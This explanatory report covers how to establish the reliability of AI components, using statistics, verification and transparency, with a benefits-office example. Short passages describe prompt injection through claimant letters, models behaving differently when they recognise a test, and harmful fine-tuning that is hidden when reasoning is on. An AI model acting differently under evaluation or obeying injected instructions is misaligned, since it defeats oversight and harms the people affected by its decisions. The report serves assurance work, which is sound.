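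Butler and Finelli also examined a less direct method, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The result depends heavily on how often the system acts. The system in their example handles ten inputs a second, so it has many chances to fail in ten hours. For a system that acts once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, they calculated that 16 days of testing would be enough for the same target. They set such systems aside because the paper was about real-time control. They also noted that checking whether an answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it. The benefits office has this problem with its caseworkers.

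Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They did not think the targets were extravagant, since even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The difficulty was showing that a system meets such a target. In failure data from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

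Butler and Finelli also examined methods that model some of the software's internal structure, and found that these need impractical amounts of testing. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining tests with other evidence supports stronger claims, but not strong enough ones. Nobody can therefore demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion even for ordinary, readable software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recalled their earlier summary of the aviation industry's answer, which was that regulators certify the software by some other, insufficient method because nobody can prove the required rate. Some readers called this summary a caricature. That other method relies largely on good engineering practice, including careful design and review, so it is not available for a model that nobody can review.

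Testing can demonstrate reliability only up to a limit, which depends on the system, the evidence that engineers can collect and how much testing the owner can afford. Littlewood and Strigini are often credited with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but in 2011 they denied having proposed one. Faster computers have extended what testing can demonstrate by making very long simulated trials possible, but doubts about the simulator, or about the program that judges the answers, then matter more than the number of tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international functional safety standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

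### What earlier evidence is worth

The test-count formula leaves out everything the office knew before testing. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao review and extend, requires only a claim the assessor can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. Many priors fit such a claim, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the tests.

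An illustration with invented priors shows how much inspection could be worth. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any tests, that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000. She wants to be 99 percent confident that it is at most one in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts a probability of θ at exactly one in 100,000, the worst rate in that range. It puts the rest just above one in 1,000, where the software misses the target but has the best chance of passing the tests anyway. After n tests without a failure, her confidence in the claim is:

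θ(0.99999)^n / [θ(0.99999)^n + (1 − θ)(0.999)^n]

This reaches 99 percent after about 2,421 tests if θ is 0.9, and after about 6,858 if θ is 0.1. The two-point prior fits Salako and Zhao's definition of the method, because moving any probability to another rate her statement allows would raise the result.

If reading the code raised θ from 0.1 to 0.9, it saved 4,437 tests, or nearly 1,500 hours of a caseworker's time. That is useful, though perhaps less than one would expect from such a large rise in confidence. Even an assessor who starts with only 1 percent confidence needs at most 9,279 tests. For a claim of one in 1,000, an office with a decent budget can therefore make up for a lot of missing inspection by testing more, as long as the software never fails.

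*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes cases in which, after even one failure, no amount of failure-free operation is enough to support the claim. The illustration is one of these cases. The assessor's statement about failure rates below one in 100,000 is compatible with software that has no faults, and on the least favourable reading, her confidence rested entirely on that possibility. A failure rules it out and leaves only rates above one in 1,000, so her confidence drops to zero and stays there however long the software then runs without failing.

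An assessor with a conventional prior, spread smoothly over many failure rates, could regain her confidence with more testing. But she would have to defend that prior, and she has little basis for doing so when the model is opaque.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice is evidence that a program may be free of faults, but only indirect evidence for any particular failure rate. A careful reviewer can have grounds for believing that a short program has no faults, but nobody has comparable grounds for believing that a large language model will never wrongly refuse an eligible claimant.

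### Assumptions behind the count

Some safety engineers reject this kind of calculation. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) points out that hardware fails at random, from causes such as radiation, while software fails systematically because of errors in its design. She considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety as though failures were random, and thinks the attempt does little to uncover the design errors that cause them.

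Butler and Finelli also regarded software as simply correct or incorrect, but its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures do too. Kläs and colleagues add that some faults will almost certainly remain in a learned component, and that estimating how often they cause a failure is better than ignoring them. This seems a good answer to the objection that a failure rate for software is meaningless. Khlaaf's other complaint remains valid, because the office cannot learn from a rate of one in 200 which claimants the model wrongly refuses or how to fix the model.

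If failures look random only because inputs do, then the failure rate depends on the inputs as well as the model, so the tests must resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the same program can be much less reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore starts from an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input will occur in use.

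At the benefits office, a trial in spring might include hardly any claims with redundancy pay. If a large factory closes in autumn, hundreds of these claims will arrive. The analyst can look up how the decision tree handles redundancy pay, but for the language model she needs a new trial. Large models may also behave differently when tested, in which case even a well-chosen sample would be weaker evidence of how they behave in use.

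Kläs and colleagues show that unfamiliar inputs lower the failure rate a component is permitted on familiar ones. They make the worst-case assumption that the stop-sign component fails on every input outside the conditions it was designed for, such as when a system designed for Germany is used in France. If one input in 2,000 falls outside those conditions, the permitted failure rate on the others drops from 0.2 percent to about 0.15 percent. By the same reasoning, if more than one in 500 falls outside, no test result can support the claim. The whole result therefore depends on an estimate of that share, which usually comes from expert judgement.

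The count also depends on the tests being independent of each other. Salako and Zhao warn that failures can cluster, and use a model in which one failure makes another more likely. For example, software might fail once in 1,000 demands overall, with nine in ten failures followed immediately by another. By their formula, it would pass 2,995 tests in a row about 74 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if its failures were independent. A batch of claims from one bankrupt employer, all with the same odd payslip, could produce such a cluster. The office can reduce this problem by testing on a random sample of the year's claims instead of one week's post.

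*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, when assessors cannot rule out that failures come in clusters and the earlier evidence is weak, a conservative assessor may become less confident as successes accumulate. For example, a good program might fail at random once in 100,000 demands, while a bad one fails once in 50 overall, but only in long spells separated by far longer good ones. The good program has about one chance in 22,000 of passing a million tests in a row, but the bad one could easily pass them all during a good spell. A million successes would therefore point to the bad program, unless the assessor has some other reason to think the software is free of faults.

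A test result applies only to the version the office tested. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on a supplier's language model, which the supplier may update without giving the customer control or even notice. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same danger in ordinary bug fixes, since a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. With conventional code, an engineer can compare two versions line by line and argue that a change affects only one function. An engineer who compares the weights of two language models can see that they differ, but not which claimants the new one will refuse. The office can ask the supplier to freeze the version, but if the supplier won't, the caseworkers may have to repeat their 1,000 hours after every update.

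Finally, software can treat similar inputs differently, although people tend to assume that it won't. An engineer who tests a bridge with ten tonnes can usually infer that it will hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software tests don't support this kind of inference, because failures arise from particular combinations of events. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, make the same point about neural networks, some of which misclassify an image after a change to a single pixel.

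The test-count formula does not strictly need this assumption, because if the sample is random and future claims come from the same population, the result holds however erratic the model is. But samples are rarely perfect, and an assessor who wants to extend a result to slightly different claims has to assume that the model treats them similarly. Dong and colleagues try to replace the assumption with evidence by measuring how often a model's answer changes within small regions around sample inputs. Some formal verification methods go further and prove that an answer cannot change within a region, but they are difficult to apply to large models.

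### The comparison with medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made perhaps the best-known objection to this emphasis on understanding in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although researchers still disagree about why it works. They trust both drugs because of their observed effects on patients. London argued that explaining a result can matter less than being able to produce it and check its accuracy. If medicine can accept a drug with an unknown mechanism because it did well in trials, it is hard to see why a benefits office should refuse a model that has passed a good trial.

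An example from medicine also shows the risk of relying on a plausible explanation. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to prevent deaths. A large trial then found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. An official could make the same mistake by approving the decision tree because its rules make sense, without checking its results.

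Drug trials are accepted despite having the same statistical limit. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the trial supports 95 percent confidence that the effect strikes fewer than one in 1,000. Doctors have to find rarer harms after approval, by which time some patients have suffered them. This may be tolerable when harm comes to one patient at a time and the drug helps many others, but waiting for failures in use would be a poor way to find out whether flight-control software is safe.

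Another reply is that the assumptions behind a drug trial are easier to defend than those behind tests of an AI model. The tablets in the pharmacy contain the same compound as those in the trial, and the manufacturer cannot replace it without notice. Patients vary, but a dose that is safe for someone who weighs 70 kilograms is rarely toxic to someone who weighs 71. Researchers also study a drug's chemistry, its toxicity and the effects of different doses before they give it to thousands of people. Even for a drug such as lithium, where they may not know why it works, they therefore have much more evidence than the result of one trial.

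Follow-up is also harder at the benefits office. A doctor can often see that a patient is getting worse, but an eligible claimant who is refused may assume the decision is correct and never appeal. The office could then go for years without noticing the error. To find such errors, it would have to send a random sample of refusals to caseworkers for a fresh decision, and keep doing so for as long as it used the model.

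These replies limit London's argument, but it still works well where the acceptable failure rate is moderate, the task is narrow, the model stays the same and someone checks the results in use. The benefits office could meet all four conditions. If it did, the larger trial, with six wrongful refusals in 1,200 eligible claims, would be a reasonable basis for approving the language model. The case would be stronger if the caseworkers the model would replace make more mistakes than it does. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 1993 that human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce the risk.

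A drug approval also covers particular uses, and assessors can limit the approval of an AI model in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, criticize the ongoing shift in assurance from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and think the focus should move back toward safe use. The office would approve one version of the model to sort one kind of claim, with a caseworker rechecking a sample of refusals. The trial would give the office little reason to use the same model for disability claims, and almost none to let the model control a factory press.

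## What can be inspected in small machine-learning components

An assessor who can inspect a model does not have to rely on tests alone, and she can inspect much more of a small model than of a large one. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides learned systems by whether experts can inspect what the model has learned. It classes linear models and decision trees as "glass-box" systems, and random forests and deep neural networks as "black-box" systems. The boundary is gradual, and software tools can recover some of what a person cannot see by reading the model.

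### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression turns such a sum into a probability. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses logistic regression in its Family Screening Tool, which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. As Rystrøm and colleagues point out, auditors can inspect the weights and see which variables raise a family's score. The weights are the same for every family, so auditors don't need to inspect them again for each case.

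The weights are harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. Suppose the benefits office used a linear model that included both a claimant's age and her years of work. These rise together, so training might give age a large positive weight and years of work a negative one that nearly cancels it. An assessor who looked only at the negative weight would conclude that a long working life counts against a claimant. To avoid this mistake, the assessor needs a statistical tool that measures how closely the inputs are correlated. Even a linear model can be too much for a person to take in when it has thousands of variables.

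### Tracing a refusal through a decision tree

Suppose part of the benefits office's decision tree looks like this:

1. Is the claimant's monthly income above £1,200? If yes, refuse. If no, go to question 2.
2. Has the claimant had more than one employer this year? If no, pay. If yes, go to question 3.
3. Did any other employer pay more than £300 a month? If yes, refuse. If no, pass the file to a caseworker.

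A woman who earns £900 a month in a shop is refused the benefit. Her answers are no, yes and yes, because until March she worked in a café for £700 a month. Under the benefit rules, a second job counts only while the claimant holds it, and she has never had two jobs at once. The training algorithm probably selected question 2 because people with several employers in a year often have a second job.

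The fault the analyst has found affects everyone who changed jobs this year, earns less than the limit and made more than £300 a month in the old job, because they all follow the same path. She can count these people in the office's records, correct the question and see that the correction leaves the other branches alone.

Reading even a simple component may not reveal all its flaws. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that declines benefits to anyone who has been unemployed for more than six months. The rule is clear and does not mention sex, but it may discriminate against women on maternity leave. An assessor would probably find this only by running the rule on real records and comparing the results for men and women. A decision tree with thousands of branches is also too long for anyone to read in full.

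### Random forests

Each tree in a random forest learns from a different random sample of the data, and the trees then vote, so no single tree decides the result. If a forest has 500 trees with ten questions each, one refusal can depend on up to 5,000 answers. When 260 trees vote to refuse and 240 vote to pay, the refusal can't be attributed to any particular question.

Correcting a fault is also harder. The question about employers might appear in 300 of the trees, with different follow-up questions in each, so the office would have to change the training data and build the forest again. A tool can estimate how much each input contributed to the vote, but this estimate is an explanation and may not match the computation. Canada's employment department declared its own random forest not difficult to explain, a more lenient judgement than the standard of Rystrøm and colleagues would support.

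### Proving a property of a neural network

A small neural network consists of units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. In a common design, the unit passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Unlike a decision tree, the network has no explicit questions for an assessor to read. She can print every weight and still not know what most of them do, but she can sometimes prove a statement about the whole network without understanding its parts.

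Take a benefit for people who work up to 16 hours a week, and a tiny network that turns weekly hours, h, into a refusal score:

score = max(0, h − 4) − 2 × max(0, h − 12)

The software refuses any claim that scores above 6. The office wants to show that the software never refuses a claim from anyone who works between 0 and 16 hours. Tests at 5, 10 and 15 hours give scores of 1, 6 and 5, so all three pass.

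The two units switch on at 4 and 12 hours, and the score follows a straight line before, between and after those points. Its highest value between 0 and 16 hours must therefore be at 0, 4, 12 or 16 hours, where the scores are 0, 0, 8 and 4. The software refuses someone who works 12 hours, although she is eligible. If the office raised the cut-off to 9, the same four values would prove that the software refuses nobody in this range, including cases a tester would be unlikely to try, such as someone who works 11 hours and 20 minutes.

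Formal verification applies this idea to larger networks. The assessor states a property: a range of inputs and a condition that the output must meet. A program called a solver then searches the range for an input whose output breaks the condition. It finds one (a counterexample), proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

Verification may well run out of time, because each unit in the network may be on or off. A network with 300 units has 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, which in practice means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

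### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified neural networks built for a real system, ACAS Xu, which helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern because certified aircraft computers have little memory. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

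Each network has 300 units and only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because a fault could lie between the tested points.

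The solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It starts with values that may contradict what some units would output and corrects them step by step. It guesses whether a unit is on or off only when repeated corrections fail. It often had to guess for only about a tenth of the units, because the limits it calculated for the others made further guesses unnecessary.

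They checked ten properties. One is that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. The solver proved this for the one network concerned in about five and a half hours. It also proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. It proved another property for 41 networks but ran out of time on the remaining four.

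One counterexample exposed a fault. With a large vertical separation and previous advice to turn weakly left, the network should have advised either the same turn or "clear of conflict", but for at least one input it advised something else. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy with the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. A counterexample can also mean that the property was too strict. Another property was broken by 35 networks, but the engineers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

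These results are much stronger evidence than a test count, but they depend on favourable conditions. The engineers had a lookup table of the advice the networks should give, and few developers have such a reference. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the networks' advice but left it to later work to show that aircraft following that advice avoid each other. They also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so they did not claim that their proofs were free of error.

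### What the tools can handle now

Solvers have improved greatly since 2017. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) tested seven tools on the same ten ACAS Xu properties in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. These properties make 186 tasks across the 45 networks. Three tools solved every task within the limit of 116 seconds per task, including those for a property on which Reluplex had run out of time.

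The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. The best tool solved all 18 tasks on it, with 17 proofs and one counterexample. These proofs cover much less than those for ACAS Xu, because each applies only to one photograph and slightly altered versions of it. Nobody can write down a range of pixel values that contains every picture of a cat, so engineers usually take one picture and check whether the network's answer stays the same when the pixels change slightly. All the VGGNet16 tasks were of this kind, with changes ranging from one pixel to the whole image.

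Size is also a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. The competition included two small vision transformers, image models that share their basic design with large language models. Each has about 70,000 parameters, roughly 2,000 times fewer than VGGNet16, yet the best tool solved only 125 of 200 tasks. The comparison is a little unfair because the organisers of that test had removed the easy tasks. But they had also simplified the transformers to make them easier to verify, and both models misclassify around two in five ordinary images.

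The competition's text tasks are closer to the benefits office example. A language model turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A network with about 4,000 parameters then sorted the lists into two classes, for example to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. The solver had to show that the small network gave the right class for every list in a box containing the lists for a sentence and its rewordings.

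The best tool solved all 1,080 tasks and found counterexamples in 647. Some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, because the box also contains lists of numbers that no sentence would produce. The proofs cover only the small network, so they offer no protection if the language model turns an unusual sentence into the wrong numbers.

Verification tools can be wrong. In one set of 50 tasks that all had hidden counterexamples, one tool wrongly reported proofs for 12 and another for 18. The overall winner found all 50 counterexamples, although its team had designed that set. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a property on one type of computer but not another because of rounding. An assessor who relies on a proof should at least run a second tool. The organisers' longer-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

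Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a later round of the competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, so the 2025 results may already understate what the tools can do.

### Evidence from the task and the data

An assessor can learn a lot about a small network even when she cannot read it or prove much about it. Suppose a factory press has a camera and a network that stops the press when it detects a hand. The network has one task, so everyone can agree on what counts as an error. All its inputs come from one camera in one place, so engineers can list the conditions it will encounter, such as gloves, poor light or a hand holding a shiny tool.

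She can also look at the training pictures. If none of them shows a glove, she knows before anyone runs a test that the network is likely to fail on pictures with gloves. If some test pictures are near-copies of training pictures, the test score is too high. The supplier of a small component can usually hand over the whole data set, and a few people can examine it in a reasonable time.

Dong and colleagues show how to quantify such knowledge. They use standard hazard analysis to work backwards from the accident to be avoided and find how often the component can be allowed to be wrong. Then they use the operational profile to weight the classifier's error rate in each small region of inputs. They prefer this to asking whether any misleading input exists, because almost every classifier has some, and users can accept a small enough risk.

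Invented figures for the press show how this works:

| What the camera sees | Share of cases | Error rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.90 per 100,000 |
| Gloved hand | 9.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 per 100,000 |
| Hand with shiny tool | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 1.00 per 100,000 |

The total is 2.89 errors per 100,000, or about one in 35,000. Over a third of these errors come from hands with shiny tools, which make up only one case in 1,000. The factory could change the tools, or collect more pictures of them and retrain the network. Engineers can reach this conclusion without reading the network's weights, but it depends on the list of conditions being complete. If workers start to wear sleeves that the engineers never considered, the estimated error rate no longer applies.

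### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its approach to machine learning on this kind of evidence. Engineers cannot trace a requirement to a particular part of a trained network, so EASA's 2024 guidance adds "learning assurance", a set of planned activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process.

Much of the work concerns data. The developer has to define the conditions in which the component will operate, then show that the data cover them. The data must be accurate, complete and representative enough for the task, and the developer must keep the final test data separate from the training data. The developer must also show that the model performs well on data it has not seen and that small changes in the input do not disrupt its performance.

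EASA treats explainability for developers separately from explainability for pilots and other users. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need enough information, including records from the model's operation, to understand how it came to behave as it does. A pilot needs a shorter explanation, in time to act on it. A network with a clear display could meet the pilot's needs but give an investigator no useful information.

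The 2024 guidance covers supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, and unsupervised learning, in which the algorithm looks for patterns without those answers. It assumes that the developer freezes the model before approval, and it leaves other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, for later. In November 2025, EASA took a step from guidance towards rules by proposing formal specifications on trustworthy AI.

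Formal verification can supply part of this evidence. The aerospace company Collins contributed three networks to the 2025 competition, with between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters each. They use sensor readings from several points in time to estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties to be verified require the estimate to stay within an expected range, and others require it to move in the right direction when certain readings change.

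According to Kaulen and colleagues, six of the seven tools solved all 62 tasks, with 39 proofs and 23 counterexamples. The counterexamples show engineers how far they can trust each estimate. They do not make the networks unfit for use, because some tasks changed the readings by as much as 40 percent. Collins offered the networks because manufacturers need high-assurance methods to get approval for safety-critical functions. The methods now seem practical for a component of this size.

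### Using an interpretable model instead

If small, readable models are much easier to assess, an office might decide to use only those. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for this in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, urging organisations that make high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black-box ones.

She argues that a separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model on every input, it would amount to the same model, and the organisation could use the explanation instead. She also found that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts, such as age or income. Her main example was a short list of rules that used a defendant's age, sex and number of previous offences. On data from a Florida county, it predicted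 rearrest about as accurately as the proprietary COMPAS tool.

Rudin proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for such decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. She also proposed a weaker rule that would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. The weaker rule seems hard to object to, because it takes little effort to follow and an assessor cannot tell without the comparison whether the black box performs any better.

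The usual objection to simple models is that they lose too much accuracy on images and text. Rystrøm and colleagues raise this objection and call the trade-off between flexibility and interpretability "a technical inevitability". They add that a model with limited complexity tends to fit the majority and neglect minorities and unusual cases. For example, a small decision tree at a benefits office might have no branch for people with foreign pensions.

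The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Limiting complexity must reduce accuracy on some tasks, but for a table of incomes and dates the loss may be close to zero. For photographs it is usually large, and a decision tree that worked directly on pixels would be useless for the factory press. Rudin pointed to image networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, so a person can see which resemblance mattered. These are easier to follow than an ordinary network, but a person still has to trust how they measure resemblance.

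The benefits office has both kinds of data. Suppose it handles 20,000 eligible claims a year, and the tree does as well as the language model except on 1,000 files with handwritten letters. On those, the tree wrongly refuses one in 50 and the language model one in 200, so using the tree would cause 15 more wrongful refusals a year. The office could avoid them by giving all 1,000 files to caseworkers, which at 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a system that an analyst can read and correct. If half the claims came with handwritten letters, the caseworkers would need more than 3,300 hours a year, and the argument for the language model would be much stronger.

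## What makes large models harder to assess

An analyst could read the benefits office's decision tree, and engineers could list most of the conditions in which a factory camera will operate. An assessor of a large language model lacks most of this evidence, partly because of the model's size and generality and partly because of how suppliers sell it. Large models can also often recognise a test, which casts doubt on the results.

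### Scale

Large models are hard to assess mainly because a single weight means very little. A computer can read all the weights in minutes. A person reading one per second without a break would need about 250 years to read a model with 8 billion weights, and many language models are far larger.

Question 2 in the decision tree is only about employers, but a neural network usually spreads each concept across many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. Suppose a foreign pension raises the values of two units in the office's language model by 1 each, while a second job raises the first value by 1 and lowers the second by 1. An analyst who looks only at the first unit sees the same value in both cases. She has to add the two values to detect a foreign pension and subtract the second from the first to detect a second job. She could work this out for two units, but in a large model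 a concept may involve thousands of them, and nobody has a list of the concepts.

Researchers can recover some of these combinations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier that took a weighted sum of a model's internal values separated test prompts from real ones fairly well in all six models studied. But the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. The analyst could look for foreign pensions in the same way, but she could not look for a concept that had never occurred to her. Even a successful search would show only that the model holds the information, and the model might not use it when it refuses a claim.

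Interpretability researchers are trying to trace what causes a model's output, but an assessor cannot yet rely on getting a complete explanation. The office therefore loses the evidence it would get from reading a design. If the language model mishandles job changers' claims as the tree does, the analyst will find the fault only if her tests include such claims. Retraining the model on corrected examples would change weights that also affect other claims, so she would have to retest those too.

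### Open-ended inputs and outputs

Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers with known ranges, so engineers could state exactly which inputs a proof covered. The office's language model takes any text. The number of possible 100-word letters drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 470 digits. Nearly all would be nonsense, but no rule separates the sensible ones from the rest. An assessor therefore cannot say what share of the possible inputs her tests have covered.

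Text can also contain instructions. A claimant might include an instruction to approve the claim in her letter, and the model might follow it, which security specialists call prompt injection. Last year's post would contain few such letters, because nobody had a reason to write them before the office used a language model. If one worked, the wording could spread quickly, and a failure rate measured on last year's claims would no longer apply. Claimants can also give a decision tree false information, but only in answer to a fixed set of questions.

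Open-ended outputs make it harder to define an error. The decision tree can only pay a claim, refuse it or pass it to a caseworker. If the language model also writes to the claimant, it might make the right decision but give the wrong deadline for an appeal, or promise a payment that the rules don't allow. The people who mark the tests have to think of each kind of mistake before they can count it.

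Rystrøm and colleagues describe how MyCity, a New York City chatbot that gave business owners guidance on local rules, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. They attribute the error to a lack of testing on the subjects the chatbot was meant to cover, and warn public bodies against relying on a supplier's general test results. More testing on those subjects might well have caught the mistake, but it could not have covered every question a business owner might ask.

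The office can make the model's outputs easier to check by accepting only "pay", "refuse" or "pass to a caseworker". It can't restrict the inputs as much, because it considered a language model only for its ability to read untidy letters.

### Undisclosed training data

The engineers who assessed the factory camera could look through the training pictures and notice that none showed a glove. The benefits office wants to know whether its language model learned from the current benefit rules, outdated rules or another country's rules. If the supplier won't say, the office can find such problems only by testing for them.

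Secret training data also makes test scores hard to interpret, because the data may include the test questions. Suppose a supplier advertises a score of 82 out of 100 on a public test about benefit law. If 40 of the questions were in the training data and the model answered all of them correctly, it answered only 42 of the other 60 correctly, or 70 percent. A customer could not work out this lower score from the advertised figure.

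*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of large models on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the company's main model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89.4 percent of them, and each company could respond before the scores became final.

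The average score was 40.69 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the drop from 2024 is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Some of the revised indicators were stricter, the list of companies was different, and half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* mentions the change in criteria when it reports the drop.

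At least some of the decline was real, since AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The averages don't show how much of the 17-point drop reflects changes like this. The index covers the models that companies offered in May 2025. It measures disclosure, so a company could earn a high score for describing a poor model in detail.

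Individual indicators are more useful to an assessor than the average. No company, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for data properties such as size, language and subject. IBM earned every point for data and other resources, which suggests that the rest of the industry could disclose much more. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits and competition give companies reasons not to.

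The office can largely avoid contaminated tests by using its own confidential files, which are unlikely to be in the model's training data unless staff have pasted them into a chatbot whose provider trains on customers' conversations. These files do not solve the problem of coverage, though, because they show how the model handles last year's claims but do not reveal what it never learned.

### Supply through an interface

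Many customers never receive a copy of the model they use. Their software sends text to the provider's computers through an application programming interface (API) and gets an answer back. The provider can update the model without notice, and can also change the hidden instructions the model receives or the filters around it.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested two OpenAI models, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through the API and the chat website. A third model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and research assistants graded the replies. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, although OpenAI described the API version as a way to study the website's model. When the researchers retested the same API address two months later, the behaviour had completely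 reversed. The sample was small and the subject is very different from benefit claims, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's name as proof of its identity.

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, looked for such changes more closely. For 30 days in September and October 2026, five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, and 15 hypothetical reforms on a separate scale. Vasilyev found three changes in the services that shifted the scores and left little or no trace in the interface. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different knowledge cutoff date on six days, and its scores changed on exactly those days. Overall, the judgments were fairly stable, and switching to another chatbot usually changed them more than waiting a month. The study tested consumer services,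 and a business customer may be able to insist on a fixed version.

Even when a model's version is fixed, its behaviour can change with its settings. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as after training on correct advice alone, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and an office that tested a model with reasoning on would have little evidence about its behaviour after such a change.

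Under these arrangements, an assessor may be unable to show that the model in use is the one she tested. A log of changes helps, and every company in the Transparency Index published one. However, six of the 13 did not disclose how they number and retire versions. The office could also run a fixed set of old claims every week and look for differences in the results. This would catch large changes, but the set would include rare cases, such as foreign widows' pensions, only if the office knew about them and added them.

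### Different answers to the same input

A language model can give different answers when it receives the same file twice, whereas a decision tree always gives the same one. The language model normally calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one partly at random. Providers often let customers reduce this randomness, but Vasilyev cites research in which accuracy still varied by up to 15 percent between runs at the lowest setting.

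In Vasilyev's data, each chatbot received the same list of questions about presidential actions twice in a row. For the Claude configurations, fewer than 1 percent of the paired scores had opposite signs, meaning the model rated the same action beneficial once and harmful once. For Gemini, it was almost 4 percent. Whether a presidential action is beneficial is a matter of opinion, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would reverse its answer on a benefit claim.

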